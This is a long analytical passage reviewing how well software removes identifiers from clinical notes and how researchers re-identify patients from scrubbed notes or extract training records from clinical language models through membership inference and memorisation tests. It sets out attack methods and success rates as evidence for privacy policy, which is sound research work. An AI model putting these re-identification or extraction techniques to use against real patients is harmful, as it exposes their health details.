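The result is limited evidence for dictionaries, because both dictionary tools came from work on Beth Israel notes and the test set had only 228 words that belonged to names. Neural methods did not all do badly, since another transformer, from Stanford and Penn, found 96 per cent of all identifiers when Burkin ran it on nursing notes from the same collection. In a Toronto children's hospital's radiology reports, which still contained the real names, the i2b2 tagger found 14 per cent of names and the best dictionary tool found 57 per cent. Some of the gap between published and repeated scores comes from changes to the answer key. Philter's developers, for example,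 had dropped occupations and ages under 90 from theirs, which makes the test easier.

### Large language models

A large language model can find identifiers by following written instructions, called a prompt, which may include a few worked examples. The user asks for either the whole note with the identifiers blanked out or a list of identifiers for another program to remove. Developers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on notes with the identifiers marked.

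*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with four specialised tools on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from a British hospital group. Two clinicians marked the identifiers, which made up 3.65 per cent of the words.

| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician, checked against the other | 0.986 | 0.967 |
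| Microsoft's de-identification service | 0.950 | 0.928 |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 0.924 | 0.874 |
| AnonCAT, adapted to the hospital | 0.850 | 0.978 |
| Phi-3-mini, ten examples | 0.904 | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B, five examples | 0.990 | 0.077 |

Llama 3 8B had the highest recall in the table because it removed so much. About 12 of every 13 words it deleted were harmless, and some were diagnoses. A still smaller model, Gemma 7B, invented medical history, including an injury "sustained one month back". Adapting a tool can also make it worse at finding some identifiers. AnonCAT at first found 24 per cent of telephone numbers, because it didn't recognise the hospital's internal extensions. After Kuo and colleagues adapted it on 365 records, it found 99 per cent, but its recall for names fell from 98 to 79 per cent.

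These results provide little evidence about patients' names, because only 31 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to patients. The rest belonged to staff. The language models also date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones do better.

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested eight models on 100 children's cancer notes from a Houston hospital. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96 per cent of the identifiers with 88 per cent precision. Stanford's TiDE, which combines a tagger with rules, found 76 per cent. Claude was much better at spotting identifiers with no standard format, such as pager numbers. It missed 61 local identifiers, such as hospital abbreviations and building names, but only 13 when the prompt named those categories. The researchers wrote that prompt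 after studying the model's mistakes on the same notes, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

The strongest models mostly run on other companies' computers. This is a bigger problem here than it was for MIMIC, because these notes still contain names. Palacios and colleagues used Amazon's cloud under a HIPAA contract that forbids keeping the notes or training on them. A hospital that doesn't want to rely on such a contract can have a large model label notes in a secure setting, then train a small tagger on those labels and run it locally.

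### Layered systems

Different methods make different mistakes, so a hospital can run several and remove whatever any of them flags, as the MIMIC team did. Moore and colleagues combined RoBERTa with PyDeID and reached 98 per cent recall for all identifiers in the nursing notes. Precision fell to about 18 per cent, only partly because of i2b2-style differences in what counts as an identifier.

Burkin's system adds a language model that runs on a single graphics card. Rules look for numbers and dates, a RoBERTa tagger looks for names and places, and the language model processes the note in 2,000-character chunks and lists the identifiers it finds. The program then searches the original note for each listed item and ignores any that aren't there, so text invented by the model can't enter the record. If any part fails, the system returns nothing.

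On the 1,307 nursing notes, the full system missed 10 of 889 identifiers, with 54 per cent precision. Without the tagger it missed 31, with 83 per cent precision. When Burkin had the language model check its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers. Having the model check another tool's findings worked better, as long as it was not allowed to reject places.

Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements in which models checked or voted on each other's work, and none beat a single well-written prompt on the combined score for recall and precision. Their four best models also shared a fifth of their misses, so voting among them could not correct those errors.

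### Why 99 per cent can be too low

Recall measures the share of identifiers a tool finds, but a patient cares whether any were left in her own note. If a tool has a 0.99 probability of finding each identifier, independently of the others, its chance of finding all 20 in a note is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the chance of at least one miss is about 18 per cent. The table repeats this calculation for other cases. Ruth's note has 10 identifiers, and the MIMIC discharge summaries in Burkin's test averaged about 59.

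| Identifiers in the note | Recall 95% | Recall 99% | Recall 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% | 6% |

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but often they aren't. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time it appears. In 1,000 notes with 20 identifiers each, a tool with 99 per cent recall misses about 200 identifiers. If the misses were scattered, they would affect some 180 notes. If they came five to a note, they would affect only 40, but those patients' names would appear repeatedly.

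Recall counts every missed identifier equally, so the most common types affect the score most. In the part of i2b2 that Moore and colleagues used for testing, 62 per cent of the marked text was dates and about 6 per cent was patients' names. A tool that missed every patient's name but found everything else would still have a recall of about 94 per cent. Developers should report recall for patients' names separately, along with the share of notes in which any identifier remains.

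### Hiding the leftovers among surrogates

MIMIC replaces identifiers with underscores, so any name still in a note is obviously real. Surrogates can hide a real name that the software missed. Suppose a tool changes the name of Ruth's daughter from Megan to Claire where the note first mentions her, but misses "Megan" in a later sentence about genetic testing. A reader might take Megan for another invented relative.

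Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight", and David Carrell, Bradley Malin and colleagues have tested it on human readers. In a 2013 pilot, surrogates concealed about 90 per cent of the leftover identifiers. In a tougher test published in 2020, four readers, two of them from the institution that supplied the notes, found only about a quarter of the real identifiers, and most of their guesses were wrong.

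This protects well against a casual reader, but it has limits. If a program always replaces "Ruth" with "Elaine", a single leftover "Ruth" among a dozen Elaines stands out. Using a different surrogate each time hides it better but makes the note confusing to read. An attacker with software might also spot leftover names better than these readers did. A neighbour who already suspects that the note is about Ruth would notice her name whatever names surrounded it.

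Even if software replaces every identifier with a surrogate, clues such as Ruth's job and her porphyria remain. Some researchers instead rewrite the whole text under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result.

### Mistakes in the answer key

All these scores depend on people having marked the identifiers correctly. Kuo and colleagues found that whenever their two clinicians disagreed, it was because one of them had overlooked something.

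Palacios and colleagues found a larger gap. Their language models removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all to be real identifiers. The team then marked the same terms wherever they occurred in ten notes, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With the corrected annotations, the standard prompt's recall on those ten notes fell from 97 to 85 per cent.

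The ten notes were the ones where the models and the annotators disagreed most, so the gap in an ordinary note is probably smaller. Most of the additions were hospital abbreviations, building names and operating room codes, and only nine were names. A hospital's abbreviation reveals little if the release already names the hospital, as MIMIC does. It matters more in a collection drawn from several hospitals, where an attacker could use it to narrow the search for a child with a rare cancer.

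*SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer corpus of 1,381 Stanford notes, chosen for diversity in patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity and in note type and length, whereas i2b2 covers patients with one disease. A language model suggested identifiers, two people reviewed each note, and a senior annotator settled any disagreements. The corpus contains 10,229 identifiers, all replaced with surrogates. Since the reviewers started from the model's suggestions, both may have overlooked identifiers the model missed, in which case the senior annotator would not have seen them.

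SHIELD shifts each patient's dates by 3 to 90 days, much less than MIMIC, which moves dates into the 2100s. A reader therefore still knows within about three months when the patient was in hospital.

Places were the hardest category in SHIELD. None of the four large models that Posada and colleagues tested found more than 66 per cent of them, and the small tagger they trained to run on hospital computers found 55 per cent. If those rates applied to Ruth's note, "Alder Falls" would have at least a one in three chance of being left in. Knowing the small town would make a bus driver with porphyria much easier to identify.

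### What the tools do to the medicine

Software can also remove too much. If a tool mistook "hemin" for a surname and deleted it, a researcher would no longer know how the doctors treated Ruth. Correct removals also lose information, since without "2 March" nobody can tell how long the doctor wanted her to stop driving.

*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) surveyed studies that used large language models for de-identification and found only one that had measured this loss. The studies are hard to compare because they used different notes and different scores. On the i2b2 data, one study reported 99 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and another reported 41 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all words that a tool classifies correctly, is also a poor measure, since a program that removed nothing from Kuo and colleagues' records would be 96 per cent accurate.

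Aghakasiri and colleagues then ran their own test on 204 Canadian letters referring patients to rheumatologists. The language model Llama 3.3 missed 66 of 7,280 identifying words and wrongly removed 2,404 others, about 12 per letter. The MIMIC-trained ClinicalBERT, which other developers had adapted for de-identification using i2b2, missed 474 and wrongly removed 27,397, about 134 per letter. Part of that difference arose because this test didn't count doctors' and clinics' names as identifiers, while i2b2 does. But on 2,000 MIMIC discharge summaries, Llama wrongly removed three times as many words as ClinicalBERT.

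Counting deleted words doesn't show which ones mattered. Deleting "the" is harmless, but deleting "no" from "no alcohol" reverses the doctor's advice. The earlier study tried to measure clinical damage by checking whether a program predicted different diagnosis codes from each note after de-identification. Ruth's codes would probably stay the same if a tool deleted the driving ban, her job or the new partner, though all three could affect her care. This measure performed poorly when clinicians checked it for Aghakasiri and colleagues.

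For research, this damage may matter more than one leftover date. A model trained on notes with missing drugs or invented injuries could also learn to make the same errors in its summaries. Recall still deserves priority when a hospital plans to publish its notes. In a secure environment, where few people see them, a hospital can reasonably accept a few more missed identifiers to keep the medical content intact.

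### Whose names stay in

An average can also hide differences between patients. Moore and colleagues warn that dictionary tools depend on the names in their lists, and that lists of common names leave out many that are more usual among minorities and recent immigrants. In their own tests, PyDeID found 94 per cent of names in the 2014 i2b2 corpus but only 47 per cent in the 2006 one, whose organisers had deliberately used odd invented names such as "Linemase D. Jesc". Real uncommon names are less strange, so the drop for actual patients should be smaller.

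In 2023, Yuxin Xiao, Tom Pollard and colleagues ran nine de-identification tools on 100 clinical templates filled with names from 16 sets, which differed by gender, race, popularity and the decade in which the names were popular. Since the surrounding text stayed the same, differences in recall came from the names. Most of the tools showed statistically significant gaps along most of these dimensions. The tools also had trouble with names that are ordinary words. The researchers suggested training the tools further on clinical text with more varied names, which a hospital could do without collecting new patient data.

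Uneven recall is also an ethical problem, because the hospital exposes some patients to more risk than others when none of them agreed to take it. Usually an ethics board has waived consent on the understanding that the software protects everyone, and a recall of 98 per cent makes that seem true. If recall is 99 per cent for most patients and 90 per cent for a small group, each name in that group's notes is ten times as likely to be missed, and the average barely shows it.

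A missed name may also harm them more. Thousands of women share the name Megan, but a rare surname may lead to a single family, so the names that tools are most likely to miss are often the ones that best identify a patient. Someone with an uncertain immigration status may also have more to lose from being found.

Before releasing notes, researchers can measure recall separately for different groups and have people check more of the notes where the software does worst. This is better than leaving these patients' notes out of the data, which would protect them but make the research less useful to them. Measuring recall by group can be difficult, though. Palacios and colleagues reported no results by group because the details that would define the groups were among the identifiers they were removing. Inserting varied names into templates avoids that problem, and SHIELD's range of patients lets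 researchers make the same comparison on real notes.

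## The NYU Langone experiment: re-identifying patients from de-identified notes

Scores for de-identification software count the identifiers it misses. In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues instead tried to work out which patients a hospital's de-identified notes described. They used Philter, the pattern-and-dictionary tool, to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone in New York. The experiment supports a broader argument that better software can't make Safe Harbor safe for clinical notes.

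### Why deleting identifiers leaves clues

Jiang and colleagues present their argument as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. Arrows run from the patient's identity to sensitive details such as birth date and ZIP code, to medical facts such as diagnoses, and to anything else a doctor might write down, such as a hobby. Arrows then run from all of these to the text of the note.

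De-identification deletes the sensitive details from a note, but the medical facts and personal details that remain still connect it to the patient. In Ruth's case, the software removes "Alder Falls" but leaves the porphyria and the school bus, which describe the same woman who lives there. A reader can infer from the bus what kind of person drives it, and from that what kind of town she lives in. Statisticians call this a backdoor path, in which two things are correlated because they share a cause, although neither affects the other. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a scrubbed note about a pregnant patient who loves dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman, probably from a wealthy neighbourhood.

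They call this a paradox because preventing re-identification through a note's medical content would mean deleting that content, which is the reason for sharing the note.

The argument is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. Almost anything true about a person is correlated with who they are, so by the same diagram even a table listing only sex and diagnosis would leak identity. The diagram also doesn't show how much a reader could learn along either path. HHS already accepts that some risk remains after de-identification, so the case against Safe Harbor depends on the size of the leak, which has to be measured by experiment.

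### Guessing six details

Jiang and colleagues started with BERT, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, trained on general text, not medical records. They trained a separate copy to predict each of six details from the de-identified notes, using the hospital's records for the correct answers. They used 80 per cent of the patients for training, 10 per cent for choosing the best version of each model and 10 per cent for the final test. Each patient's notes stayed in the same group, so the models couldn't score well just by recognising a patient from the training notes.

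The last column of this table follows the list of identifiers in *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022).

| Detail | Possible values | Does Safe Harbor require its removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | No |
| Year of the note | 10 (2012 to 2021) | No |
| Month of the note | 12 | Yes |
| Borough | 6, including "others" | Yes, but the first three digits of the ZIP code can stay |
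| Income of the patient's area | 2 (above or below the median) | No |
| Insurance | 2 (public or private) | No |

The six details are meant as rough substitutes for Sweeney's birth date, sex and ZIP code, but they are much coarser. Together they allow 5,760 combinations, whereas Sweeney's details allowed 56,940 within a single ZIP code.

Safe Harbor lets a hospital publish most of the attributes in the table that the models had to guess, and strictly prohibits only the month. It effectively permits disclosing the borough because the first three digits of a New York ZIP code nearly always identify it (104 is the Bronx and 112 is Brooklyn), and each of those areas has far more than 20,000 people. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that notes reveal information Safe Harbor is meant to remove, but it also shows that the rule removes little information.

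The models did better than random guessing on all six details, even with only 1,000 training examples. This was a weak baseline, because it gave every value the same chance. The models got the patient's sex right more than 99.7 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because notes often contain words like "she" and "his". Month was the hardest detail to predict. A note might still reveal roughly when it was written, since a Covid test, for example, puts it in 2020 or later.

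### What a note reveals about the borough

Jiang and colleagues tested how well the model could predict a patient's borough from three versions of the text. It reached an AUROC of 0.586 with the diagnosis alone, a little better than chance, 0.784 with the whole de-identified note, and 0.828 with the original note, including identifiers.

Diagnoses contain some information about address because illness and wealth vary between neighbourhoods. In NYU's records the average hospital stay ranged from under four days in some ZIP codes to almost nine in others, and the share of patients with government insurance ranged from 6 to 88 per cent. (The researchers added random noise to these figures, under differential privacy, before publishing them.)

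Jiang and colleagues conclude from the small gap between 0.784 and 0.828 that the "vast majority" of re-identification risk comes from the content that people consider safe to share. The numbers don't support this. An original note often contains the patient's name, and anyone who has the name doesn't need to guess the borough to identify the patient. The comparison shows only that the identifiers in a note add little to what the rest of the text reveals about where the patient lives.

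The 0.784 may not come only from medicine and hobbies, either. Philter misses some identifiers, as it did in Burkin's test, and a leftover street or clinic name would give the model the borough directly. NYU Langone also has three sites, and if their doctors use different templates or abbreviations, a model could learn to recognise the site and guess that the patient lives nearby. The diagnosis-only result mostly avoids these problems and is by far the weakest of the three.

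### From six guesses to one patient

In the second stage, the attacker has a list of patients with the six details for each one. The attacker feeds a scrubbed note to the models, finds everyone on the list who fits the predictions, and picks one of them at random. Jiang and colleagues define the risk as:

risk = (chance that the true patient is in the matched group) × 1 / (number of people in the group)

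As an example with invented numbers, suppose the predictions match 29 people on the list, and the matched group includes the true patient for 10 notes out of every 100. The risk of re-identification is then 0.10 × 1/29, or 0.34 per cent. Keeping the two most likely boroughs instead of one would make the group more likely to include the patient, but the patient would be harder to pick out of a larger group. If the group included the true patient for 16 notes out of 100 but grew to 58 people, the risk would fall to 0.28 per cent.

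Jiang and colleagues tried every way of hedging the attacker's guesses, and the highest risk they found was 0.34 per cent, or about one note in 294. When the attacker ignored the text and always guessed the most common values, the highest risk was 0.0091 per cent, or about one in 11,000. The models therefore made a correct match about 37 times as likely.

The calculated chance that the true patient is in the group is probably slightly too low. It is the product of the success rates for the six details, which assumes that the models' errors are independent. If a note that misleads one model tends to mislead the others, all six guesses are correct more often than the product implies.

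### What happens when the list grows

The size of the list matters because a list with ten times as many people has about ten times as many who fit any set of predictions. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack on roughly 17,000 patients, which matches the number they held back for testing, a tenth of the total.

The result for guessing the most common values also suggests that the risk was calculated for a list of 17,028 people rather than all 170,283 patients in the study. Suppose 55 per cent of the people on a list are women, and the attacker always guesses "female" and then picks a woman at random. The true patient is a woman 55 per cent of the time, but the attacker is choosing from 55 per cent of the list, so the risk is one divided by the length of the list. For 17,028 people that is 0.0059 per cent, which is close to the reported 0.0091. For all 170,283 patients it would be 0.0006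 per cent, which is far below the reported figure.

So the 0.34 per cent applies to a list of about 17,000 people. If the models stay equally accurate and the six details equally coarse, the risk per note falls as the list grows:

| Who is on the list | People | Chance of a correct match, per note |
|---|---|---|
| The test patients | 17,028 | 0.34% |
| Every patient in the study | 170,283 | 0.034% |
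| New York City | about 8.5 million | 0.0007% |
| All Americans in urban areas | 278 million | 0.00002% |

Jiang and colleagues warn that accepting a risk of 0.34 per cent means accepting the exposure of "over 800,000 individuals". They get this figure by applying the rate to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas, though the multiplication gives about 945,000. The extrapolation doesn't hold because the expected number of correct matches doesn't grow with the number of people on the attacker's list. In the test set, an attacker with one note for each person on the list would expect 17,028 × 0.0034, or about 58, correct matches. A longer list would give the attacker more notes to try, but each would have a proportionally lower chance of being matched correctly.

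A more generous estimate assumes the attacker knows each patient's city. That would yield about 58 matches for every city the size of New York, or about 1,900 nationwide. To reach 945,000, the attacker would need a separate, complete list for every 17,000 patients, roughly as if every hospital in America had leaked its patient register.

The same problem affects their estimate that about 170 patients in MIMIC-IV could be re-identified. It applies the 0.34 per cent to the roughly 50,000 patients who were in intensive care, three times as many as in the test. By the reasoning above, the number would again be about 58, and the attacker would need Beth Israel Deaconess's own list of those patients.

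### What the attacker had and lacked

An outsider would struggle to copy this attack because Jiang and colleagues trained their models on notes from about 136,000 patients, labelled with the correct answers. Their attacker either works inside the hospital or has stolen its records. Models trained on far fewer labelled notes still beat chance, but they improved with more.

The list is an even bigger assumption, because it has to include the month and year of each patient's note. *Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets* describes the usual imagined attacker as matching records against a voter list, and some legal scholars would count only public information. A voter list gives a person's address and often their sex, but not when they went to hospital or who insures them. Sex, borough and area income alone would divide the 17,028 test patients into at most 24 groups averaging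 at least 700 people, too many to pick out the right person.

Jiang and colleagues reply, correctly, that hackers keep stealing patient records. Insurers and employers also hold some of this information legally. But a thief with a hospital's visit records would usually already have the diagnosis codes, so the notes would add only what the codes leave out. For Ruth, that includes her drinking and the address where she is hiding from her husband.

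In other ways the attacker was surprisingly weak. The model was tiny by 2026 standards and had no access to the web. The final choice within the group was random, although a sensible reader would look for the person who drives a bus. The six details also leave out age, which Safe Harbor allows in a note if it is under 90. If the list had birth dates, a group of 29 adults would often contain only one person of the right age, and the risk in the invented example would rise from 0.34 per cent towards 10 per cent. Age would help less with a long list. Even if it made every match 70 times as likely, the expected number of matches among 278 million people would be about 4,000.

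Jiang and colleagues expect an AI agent with a much larger model and web search to do better, but they didn't test one. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested such agents on invented interviews about people's work, and web search improved re-identification for all four models run both with and without it. But the interviews were based on real people who had publicised themselves on Reddit, and a school bus driver has much less online for a search engine to find.

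Better information may matter more than a better model. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a model fill in details that annotators had masked in European court judgments. Switching to a version that reasons before answering raised the best score from 49 to 57 per cent when the model could consult the original judgments, but only from 14.5 to 15.3 per cent when it had just general background material.

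### The Weill Cornell study

In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) report a much higher figure from Weill Cornell Medicine, another New York hospital group. Their system matched 9 per cent of notes to the right patient after software had masked every identifier it found.

The notes came from people treated for heart failure between 2008 and 2018. Morris and colleagues trained two neural networks together. One turns a note into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a patient's profile, the set of facts the hospital holds about that person. Training moves each note's numbers closer to those of its own patient's profile and further from those of other profiles. After training, the system ranks several thousand profiles for each masked note, and a note counts as matched only if the true patient's profile ranks first.

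The researchers tested three de-identification tools at different strengths. With almost nothing masked, the re-identification system found the right patient about 90 per cent of the time. The best tool, a version of ClinicalBERT, cut this to about 40 per cent by masking 5 per cent of the text. When the tool masked more than 20 per cent, the system still found 9 per cent of the patients.

Weill Cornell's 9 per cent is so much higher than NYU's 0.34 per cent partly because its profiles were far more detailed. NYU used six broad details, whereas the Weill Cornell profiles could include the street address, full ZIP code, medical record number and exact date of birth, so a single number that the software missed could be enough to identify the patient. The Weill Cornell system also chose the most likely patient, while the NYU attacker picked at random from a group.

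The choice of notes also mattered. When Morris and colleagues used the first note in each patient's file, the system matched only 5 per cent of patients. They then chose the notes that contained the most details from the profile and let the system read about four times as much of each, and accuracy on the training notes rose to 90 per cent. The 9 per cent result therefore applies to unusually revealing notes, and an attacker would probably match a smaller share of patients from ordinary progress notes.

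It's also unclear how much of the 9 per cent should count against de-identification itself. When Morris and colleagues examined the correct matches on heavily masked notes, about half depended on quasi-identifiers. In one case, nobody else in the database had the same combination of age, sex and city. The other half presumably depended on identifiers that the software had missed but better software could catch. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* points out that an attack on badly de-identified data reveals little about how well proper de-identification works.

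There is thin evidence that better software helps. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, combined 13 detection tools on German discharge letters, then tried to link letters about the same person and did no better than chance. But the researchers had inserted invented names into letters that were already de-identified. The method also linked only 2.73 per cent of cases when they left the text alone, so these letters were hard to link to begin with.

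The Weill Cornell system may be most useful as a test hospitals run on their own notes before releasing them. A hospital already has the patient profiles, so it can find the notes that are easiest to match to patients and mask those more heavily. Morris and colleagues suggest using this test to decide how much to mask. A hospital willing to accept correct matches for 1 per cent of patients would keep masking until the system's match rate fell below that. For the notes they studied, this would have meant masking more than a fifth of the text.

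### Is 0.34 per cent small?

Jiang and colleagues say that statistics alone can't decide what risk is acceptable, and the law gives little guidance because HHS has never put a number on "very small" risk. Earlier estimates for coded data under Safe Harbor were lower. *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics* cites one analysis in which 0.04 per cent of people were unique and another in which researchers correctly re-identified 0.01 per cent of records. The NYU percentage comes from a list of 17,000 people, so it can't be compared with one from a national population, even though it looks alarming next to these estimates.

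A person who carried out the NYU attack would be wrong 293 times out of 294, and would have no way of telling which match was right. The attack is therefore nearly useless for blackmail, but an employer who acted on a wrong match could still refuse a job to someone who had never had the illness. Stronger attackers may also be able to tell which matches are right. When Wen and Li kept only the answers their agents marked as high-confidence, 89 to 97 per cent of the names from the six best agents were correct.

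The bigger problem is that 0.34 per cent is an average over patients whose risks differ greatly. A patient who shares all six details with 60 others is quite safe, but one whose combination is unique on the list is exposed every time the models guess correctly. A hospital deciding whether to release notes would learn more from the number of patients in very small groups than from the average. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of medical AI systems that consult one another, counts a patient as re-identified when the details fit ten people or fewer. The threshold comes from the agency that runs Medicare, which doesn't publish counts below 11.

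Even that wouldn't protect Ruth, because neither of the New York hospital studies considered an attacker who already knows her. Suppose the Alder Falls district has 40 drivers, two of them 52-year-old women. A colleague who reads the note starts with a group of two, so the formula gives a risk of one half even without using the seizure. If the colleague also remembers that Ruth was off work in February, the group shrinks to one. The colleague doesn't need a model, and neither Philter nor the other tools would have removed the mention of the bus.

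The NYU result probably overestimates the risk from strangers, since few will ever have a complete list of patients with the dates of their notes, but it probably underestimates the risk from an insider with birth dates and a modern model. The causal argument is most convincing for people like Ruth, whose lives or illnesses are unusual, and a citywide average reveals least about these patients.

### What Jiang and colleagues recommend

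Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have a fix, but they want regulators to stop treating notes as either identified or safe, and to make access depend on how risky the data is. Researchers who want the riskiest notes would go through strict vetting and regular independent audits. This recommendation fits the experiment best because the attack needs both the notes and a list, and a hospital can control who gets the notes. PhysioNet already vets people who want MIMIC, but its agreement gives it no right to audit them. British secure data environments go further and keep the notes from leaving.

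They would also put digital watermarks in shared datasets, so that someone who finds a leaked copy can trace where it came from. This might make researchers more careful, but it would not stop an approved user from recognising a patient.

They think patients should be told that de-identification lowers the risk but doesn't guarantee anonymity, and should have a right to know when and how others use their data. That seems right whatever the true percentage is. But an honest notice would be hard to write because the risk depends so heavily on who is looking. Telling patients that strangers are unlikely to recognise them but a spouse might would be more accurate than giving any single number.

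Another proposal, from Jiang and colleagues, is to test whether data is useful before sharing it and keep it private if it isn't. Some methods can estimate how much one hospital's records would improve another's model without either side revealing them. This could spare many patients a risk that benefits nobody. It may also cause problems for research, because researchers can't always predict which notes will matter.

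They recommend that researchers work on synthetic notes with differential privacy and label each dataset with its privacy limits. They also say that engineering can't solve the problem without legal liability to back it up, though HHS currently has no authority over outsiders.

Updating the rule itself would be harder. Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information* notes that, under Expert Determination, a finding of very small risk may need to be reassessed as technology changes. Safe Harbor has no equivalent, and hospitals still use its original list.

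Jiang and colleagues argue that a model trained on de-identified or synthetic notes should be subject to the same privacy rules as the notes, as PhysioNet already asks for models trained on MIMIC.

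## The American Family Cohort experiment: what a trained model gives away

Whether a trained model needs the same protection as its training notes depends on how much of those notes someone can extract from it. In 2021, that amount seemed very small. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on MIMIC-III after inserting invented names where de-identification had removed the real ones. This made the training data resemble a hospital's raw notes without putting real patients at risk. They then gave the model each patient's name and had it score possible diagnoses.

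Lehman and colleagues checked the scores against the patients' ICD-9 codes, the diagnosis codes that American hospitals then used for billing, and found an AUROC of 0.614. Ranking diagnoses by how common they were, in the same order for every patient, gave an AUROC of 0.926, so an attacker would have done better with that ranking than with the model.

The list is an odd baseline, though. ICD-9 has thousands of codes that apply to almost nobody, so ranking high blood pressure near the top and rare diseases near the bottom is right for nearly everyone. The list would also rank porphyria near the bottom for Ruth, so it could never reveal the kind of fact a patient wants to hide. Still, a model that had linked names to illnesses should have scored well above 0.614.

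Part of the explanation is that clinical notes seldom use the patient's name. Only about 28,000 of the 46,520 patients in MIMIC-III had their name anywhere in the notes, and most of those patients' notes gave it only once. Doctors write phrases like "52-year-old woman", so names rarely appeared near a diagnosis. BERT also learned only to fill in hidden words, whereas a GPT model learns to predict the next word and can continue any text it is given. Other researchers had already got GPT-2 to reproduce names, telephone numbers and email addresses from its training data. *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy Preserving* (2024) cites three unsuccessful attempts to do the same with BERT models. Lehman and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated attack than theirs might work.

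### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a piece of text tries to work out whether a model was trained on it. Models usually predict their training text slightly better than other text, so the attacker can measure the model's error on the text and guess that it was in the training data if the error is low. Membership alone may reveal something private, even though the attacker gets no new text. If a clinic trained a model only on the notes of its HIV patients, anyone who could show that a man's note was in the training data would learn that he has HIV.

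Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, tested membership inference attacks on models trained on MIMIC-III and on private notes from other American hospitals. They scored each attack by taking the share of training texts it flagged and subtracting the share of other texts it flagged. The highest score was about 7 per cent, for GPT-2, when the attacker could inspect the model's internals. For example, an attack that flagged 57 of 100 training texts and 50 of 100 others would score 7 per cent and be right 107 times out of 200.

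That average is barely better than tossing a coin, but the attack worked better when Jagannatha and colleagues combined all of a patient's notes. It also tended to work better on patients like Ruth, who have rare combinations of diagnoses. The smallest model leaked least, at about 2 per cent, and the models that fill in blanks leaked less than GPT-2.

Later results vary widely. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked Llemr, a model that answers questions about MIMIC-IV records, and got an AUROC of 0.54. When they set the attack to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of outside examples, it found 1.46 per cent of the training examples. Rewording the questions made almost no difference, so an attacker wouldn't need the exact training text. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes an attack that concentrates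 on the words that are hardest for a model to predict. Against a small Llama model fine-tuned on clinical notes, it found 42.5 per cent of the training examples at the same false alarm rate.

Given 1,000 training examples and 1,000 others, the attack on Llemr would flag about 15 training examples and 10 others, a difference too small to be useful. The attack on the Llama model would flag 425 training examples and 10 others. The newer method found only 5 per cent of the training examples when the target was GPT-2, so success depends on the model as well as the attack, and a reassuring result for one clinical model is weak evidence that another is safe.

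### The Yale records

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that predict the next word copy their training text. They gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a training document and checked whether its continuation included 30 consecutive tokens of the original, which is a sentence or two.

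Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained partly on MIMIC notes, repeated MIMIC-III text at a rate of 15.32 per cent on this measure. The rate for Llama 2, the general model it was built on, was 0.10 per cent. The Me-LLaMA model was larger, with 13 billion parameters to Llama 2's 7 billion, and larger models memorise more, but size is unlikely to explain a 150-fold gap. The result supports PhysioNet's restriction on such weights, although MIMIC's text no longer contains names and some of what the model copied was probably standard wording.

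Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health that still contained names. Training raised the accuracy of the model's first-choice diagnosis from 48.6 to 54.8 per cent. But when they prompted the model with its training records, the 10,000 outputs included 3,192 items of PHI that were also in the corresponding patient's record.

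Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Li and colleagues don't count patients' names separately from staff names, and their example of a name is a doctor who signed a report. The total therefore doesn't mean that the model exposed 3,192 patients, or even 901.

They also read 200 outputs and found 98 pieces of potentially sensitive information that fell outside the usual definition of PHI. They chose the 200 from outputs that overlapped substantially with the original record, so this doesn't mean that half of all outputs were sensitive. Of the 98 pieces, 32 only revealed who had given the medical history, such as a daughter, 29 were laboratory findings, and 19 were histories of alcohol, drug or other substance use. Ruth could lose a job if her drinking were revealed, but "daughter provided history" would harm nobody.

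Automated software had also missed 30 items of PHI in the same 200 outputs. That total makes the de-identification look worse than it was, because 23 of the 30 gave the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows a hospital to publish.

The fine-tuned model's copying rate rose from 2 per cent with a 50-token prompt to 28 per cent with the first 500 tokens of a record. The original Llama 3, which had never trained on these records, reached 7 per cent with the longer prompt. Hospital notes are so repetitive that a model can often reproduce the next passage by copying from the previous one.

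In all these tests, the attacker starts with the opening of the patient's record. Someone who has the first page of Ruth's discharge summary already knows much of what she wants to hide.

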